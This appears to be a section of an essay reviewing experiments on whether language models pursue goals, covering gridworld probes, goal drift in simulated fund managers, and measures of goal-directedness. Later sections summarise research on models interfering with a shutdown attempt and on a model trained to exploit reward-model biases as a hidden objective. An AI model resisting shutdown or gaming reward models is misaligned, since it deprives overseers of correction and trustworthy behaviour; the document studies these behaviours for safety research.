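Suppose developers reward a model for finishing coding tasks quickly, and it later cuts corners in an unrelated job. Someone might conclude that it has acquired the goal of finishing quickly. Researchers could compare it with a copy that hasn't had this training but has read a description of it. If the copy cuts corners too, reading about the training was enough to produce the behaviour, so the result doesn't distinguish a goal that training created from a response to the description. If it doesn't cut corners, training did something that the description did not. The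 researchers would first have to check that the copy can use such a description on another task, since a small model may be unable to.

In people, being told something and learning it from experience can look the same in one test and different in another. Olsson and Phelps gave some people a shock after showing them a face, let others watch someone else get the shock, and told a third group to expect a shock after seeing the face. Afterwards, people in each group reacted to the face with the same fear. But when the face appeared too briefly to be seen consciously, the group that had only been told no longer responded. A copy of a model that is only told something may likewise differ from a model trained on it just because reading and training work differently. Schulz and Scheuber therefore consider the told copy's failure to show a change weaker evidence than a missed forecast.

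Using a told copy also doesn't rule out every influence of text. Rewards may strengthen a character that the model learned from text, and the model may then behave as that character would in situations the rewards never covered. An observer might predict its behaviour well from the character's goals. But "it plays a ruthless trader" and "it wants profit" may give the same predictions except in situations where a ruthless trader would do something unprofitable.

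Schulz and Scheuber examined 43 published studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms or induce comparable states in them. None of the studies of text-trained machines ruled out extrapolation with a forecast or a told copy. In 13 of the 43, the study's own data supported some alternative explanation. In most of these, a description or an instruction was enough to reproduce at least part of the change. Two language models classified the studies, and no human checked their work. Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation experiment for language-model agents that would include a told copy, but no one has run it yet.

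### A key without a door

Gridworlds allow a simpler comparison, because the stated goal implies which moves are best. The model that Arghal and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, performed as well on rotated and reflected grids as on the originals. This counts against descriptions tied to a particular layout, such as "it heads for the bottom right". But a model that extrapolates from text about shortest routes should also perform well on rotated grids.

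In another set of grids, the model had to fetch a key to open a door that blocked its way. It reached the goal in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were the best available. This result doesn't favour ascribing a goal over extrapolation from text, because both predict success. The prompt explained what the key and door did, and fetching a key for a locked door is one of the most familiar sequences in games. The same result would be strong evidence of a goal in an agent that had learned only from mazes without keys.

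When there was no door, the model sometimes moved toward the key, even though it was useless. On average, 97.2% of moves were still optimal, so the goal of reaching the marked square predicted nearly all the model's behavior. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the mistakes reflect an association between keys and progress that the model learned from text, perhaps about games.

They proposed this explanation after seeing the behaviour, but another of their tests is relevant to it. They gave the model two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The stated goal gives no reason to prefer either route, while the association favours the one with the key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. This should be compared with how often it would have taken the same route without the key, which need not be half the time. It also reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids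 without a key (71.4% compared with 75.5%).

The model might instead have believed that the key could be useful. Telling it that the grid has no door would help separate these explanations, because a model that took the key as a precaution should then leave it alone, while a learned attraction to keys might persist. Until someone tries this, the best prediction seems to combine the stated goal with a weak attraction to keys, much as Mini and colleagues had to combine two destinations with several distances to predict their mouse's behavior.

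### Reading the model's map

When the model makes a wrong move, it may be pursuing the right goal but representing the grid incorrectly. To look for independent evidence of how it represented the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's activations. One probe, a small nonlinear network, identified the contents correctly about 70% of the time. Even in the largest grids, it placed the model and its goal within two squares of their true positions on average.

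The researchers then worked out the best moves on these decoded maps. On average, about 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the decoded map. This suggests that many mistakes came from false beliefs, but some of the agreement is probably luck. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often bring the model closer to its goal, so a wrong move has a good chance of being right on a slightly different map. In the most maze-like grids, where such luck should be rarer, the share fell to 37%. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grids somewhat better than they fitted the decoded maps, so the decoded maps can't be an accurate record of everything the model used.

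The probes also recovered part of the model's plan. After the model reasoned in writing, they predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time. Before the reasoning, they predicted all five of the next moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, since predicting that the model will keep moving in the same direction should do better.

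Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with activations from a grid in which the model or its goal was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they did this in every layer at once, either where the network processes the grid or immediately before its answer. Edits to one layer at the kind of position the probes had read from had no effect. Replacing every layer's activations for the grid is close to showing the model a different grid, so these experiments don't show that the model uses the map the probes decoded.

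Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, had more success with programming tasks. Their prompts listed two to four operations to write in order, such as checking whether a list of words contains any palindromes. In Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, they found 122 attention heads, components that bring information from earlier text to the current position, whose combined output represented the next operation. They copied this output from a program in one language into a program in another, and the model wrote the same operation in the new language. This worked up to 96% of the time, depending on where they took the output from. (Another language model judged the results and gave credit for partial matches.)

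A description in terms of likely phrases would not have predicted this, because the two languages use different words and symbols for the same operation. A better description of how the model extrapolates is that it represents what the next piece of code should do, as any good predictor of code must. The researchers call this representation a "sub-goal", but the label adds little to that prediction. They also report that models of this size do not robustly persist past unexpected obstacles. Such persistence would distinguish an outcome the model pursues from a step it is about to write.

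Their account of how the model keeps track of its task does make a new prediction. They propose that the model keeps rereading the instructions, compares them with the work already done, and continues with whatever is missing. If so, changing what the heads read should redirect the model. They made 250 heads read a different list of operations while the others read the original, and the model wrote the next operation from the substituted list in about 94% of cases. When they instead replaced the heads' record of progress with one from a program further along, the model skipped ahead as predicted in about 57% of cases, compared with 3% for randomly chosen heads.

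Someone who thinks the goal is stored inside the model would expect later text to have little effect on it. But if the model has to keep recovering the goal from its context, long or misleading context might cause it to deviate from that goal.

### Does the model try as hard as it can?

Poor performance can mean that a model lacks an ability or that it has the ability and doesn't use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with the formula

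goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score).

They estimate the model's abilities by testing each part of a task separately. In one task, a model must build the tallest possible two-block tower, but its measurements of the blocks' heights are noisy, so it should measure each block several times. The researchers first record how accurately it measures a block when that is its only job, then simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured as accurately during the whole task. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated towers average 18 cm, and the model's own towers average 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 2/3, because it achieved 2 cm of the possible 3 cm improvement over random towers. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

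They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of 1, especially in tasks that required measuring. Every model measured blocks less often when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor pair of towers. Long context didn't explain the decline.

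The most useful result for prediction is that the models ranked in roughly the same order on four different tasks. The order was also similar, with some exceptions, when the researchers ranked them by how often they measured a block or by whether they rebuilt a fallen tower. Goal-directedness is therefore somewhat like thirst in Miller's example, a single quantity that connects several behaviours. It also predicts something that a list of abilities doesn't. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers to a given design, but no better than other models when it also had to plan them.

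However, the quantity need not be commitment to a goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would also lead them to take fewer measurements. In another test, the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. The model did better when encouraged and worse when discouraged, although its stated goal stayed the same. One could probably have predicted this from how people respond to such remarks, but not from the stated goal alone.

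### Goals that drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep a goal when later text favours a different one. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, gave it a goal such as minimizing emissions. The agent then received emails and news articles favouring a competing goal, such as higher profits, but no message directly told it to change its goal.

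The drift score measures how much less of its budget the agent put into suitable stocks with this pressure than without it. A fall from 80% to 60% would score 0.2. The researchers counted any improvement as 0, which makes small scores hard to interpret. If two runs under identical conditions typically differed by 0.1 in a random direction, half the pairs would score 0.1 and half 0, so an agent that hadn't drifted would average 0.05.

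The actual scores were much higher than that. When the prompt only stated the goal, the four agents scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was to maximize profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was to minimize emissions. A more strongly worded prompt reduced drift in every case, and the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept its goal almost perfectly over more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

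These results alone don't favour extrapolation from text, because an agent whose deeper goal was to serve the fund might reasonably listen to its stakeholders. In a more informative second experiment, the researchers told the agents to pursue one goal temporarily as a means to another, then return to their original goal when they had met a target. An agent that wanted the original outcome should then change its investments, however long it had worked on the temporary goal, whereas a model that continues the pattern in its context should be less likely to change them after more examples of the old behaviour. All four agents drifted more after longer temporary phases, though by very different amounts. Arike and colleagues found that drift correlated with a growing tendency to match patterns as the context got longer.

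These agents' weights didn't change, which limits their resemblance to overtrained rats. Starting a new conversation would remove the old investments from the context, leaving no pattern for the agents to continue.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent models generally resisted the original pressures better but remained susceptible to earlier context that set a pattern. In one test, the researchers changed the system prompt partway through from maximizing profits to an environmental goal. The GPT models and Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably switched at once, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to. Relying on the current instructions would have given the right prediction for the first group, and relying on the preceding behaviour would have done so for the second, but an observer could not tell from either rule alone which models belong in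 which group.

### Persisting too long

A model can also keep pursuing a goal when it should switch to another. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested this with a fishing game, in a side study reported in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. Players fill a net with one kind of animal while the number of each kind on offer keeps changing. They can switch kinds at any time, but then they lose what they have collected. People tend to stick with their first choice too long.

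The researchers calculated an indifference point for each player, which is how much better switching has to be before the player is as likely to switch as to stay. The ideal value is 0, and a higher value means the player persists too long.

| Player | Average indifference point | Average nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
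| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Too few switches to calculate | Fewer than people |

If we ascribe to every player the goal of filling as many nets as possible, and assume that it can work out how, we should expect values near 0, but none of the players fits this. Expecting models to copy people's habits predicts Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B well but the others badly. Centaur, a model that researchers fine-tuned on psychology experiments to behave like people, switched too early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned its first choice in only 10 of 40 games, and only once in each. An observer might have thought it the most determined player, but it filled fewer nets as a result. The human data were public, so the two models that matched people may have seen the data in training.

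In the main study, players chose which potion to brew and tried to discover its recipe. GPT-5 got 87% of its chosen recipes right, compared with 40% for people, but it had mostly repeated one easy potion. In a surprise test on all the potions, it got only 22% right, compared with 64% for people. The goal of succeeding on each attempt predicts this behavior well, unlike the goal of learning the recipes.

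Claude Sonnet 4.5 is harder to describe in terms of either goal. It chose the same potion again 93% of the time but got the recipe right in only 7% of attempts. When Molinaro and colleagues kept the structure of the game but replaced the potions with acrobatic moves, its success rate rose to 45%. With invented words, it was 17%. Someone who knew only the goal and the rules would have predicted the same result each time. The wording mattered, as extrapolation from text suggests it might, but we can't work out from that idea alone which wording would help. Forecasts from other models, made before the game, could have tested whether anything in the text indicated this.

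### Was it self-preservation?

People are quickest to ascribe goals to language models when the models do something alarming. In "Lessons from a Chimp" (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too much human psychology to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. They think research on scheming risks the same mistakes. Herbert Terrace, who ran one of the ape projects, eventually concluded from video recordings that his chimpanzee was largely imitating signs its teachers had just made. A language model that appears to scheme may similarly be following cues in its prompt.

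They criticize how researchers test for motives, but leave open whether models have them. One remedy is to vary something that would affect the model's behavior under one explanation but not the other. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda did this in "Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?" (2025). Palisade Research had reported that some models, while working through a series of simple problems, interfered with an attempt to shut them down. The models might have been trying to preserve themselves, or they might have been trying to finish their task, since the instructions didn't make clear whether finishing it or allowing the shutdown was more important.

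When Rajamanoharan and Nanda explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, it stopped resisting. The same change worked for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. A strong desire for self-preservation gives no reason to expect this, since the shutdown was just as final as before. The goal of completing the assigned task does predict it, so one goal ascription did better than another here. But the description "it follows whichever instruction seems most important" predicts the result equally well. The result also doesn't rule out a weak preference against being shut down that clear instructions can override.

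### A goal that researchers put there

In "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a goal into a language model, so they knew in advance what goal it had. Developers often use reward models, programs that rate a language model's answers during training. The researchers trained the language model on invented documents that described about fifty biases in reward models, such as giving higher ratings to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases, and it also exploited the few they had left out of this second stage.

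Ascribing the goal of pleasing reward models predicts that the model will exploit the held-out biases, which a list of its trained responses would not predict. However, a better description of how the model extrapolates is that it writes whatever reward models rate highly according to its documents, and this makes the same prediction as the goal. It could help to test the original model by having it read the documents and training examples without the extra training. If it still exploited the held-out biases, the extra training would not have been necessary for that behavior.

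Devaluation would test the goal more directly. Researchers could give the trained model new documents that report that reward models no longer like chocolate, but that neither mention recipes nor ask for any. The model should then add less chocolate to recipes if it adds it to please reward models, and as much as before if it has only learned a habit of adding it.

### Steady errors and scattered ones

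Ascribing a goal to an agent is most useful for prediction if the agent errs in the same direction each time. In "The Hot Mess of AI" (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues measured whether models' mistakes are consistent in this way. They divided error into bias, which remains after averaging over many attempts, and variance, which comes from differences between attempts. They call the share of error that comes from variance "incoherence". If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 14 has an average squared error of 16, all from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has an average squared error of 16, all from variance.

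In these experiments, errors generally became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but not reliably so on hard ones. If this also holds for agents on long, difficult tasks, ascribing a single wrong goal to an agent will often be a poor way to predict exactly how it fails.

Bias doesn't establish a goal, however, since the image classifier that treated snow as a sign of wolves also made consistent errors. Variance doesn't rule out a goal either, because an agent that pursued one proxy in some runs and a different one in others would look incoherent on this measure, even if an observer could predict the rest of each run from its first few moves.
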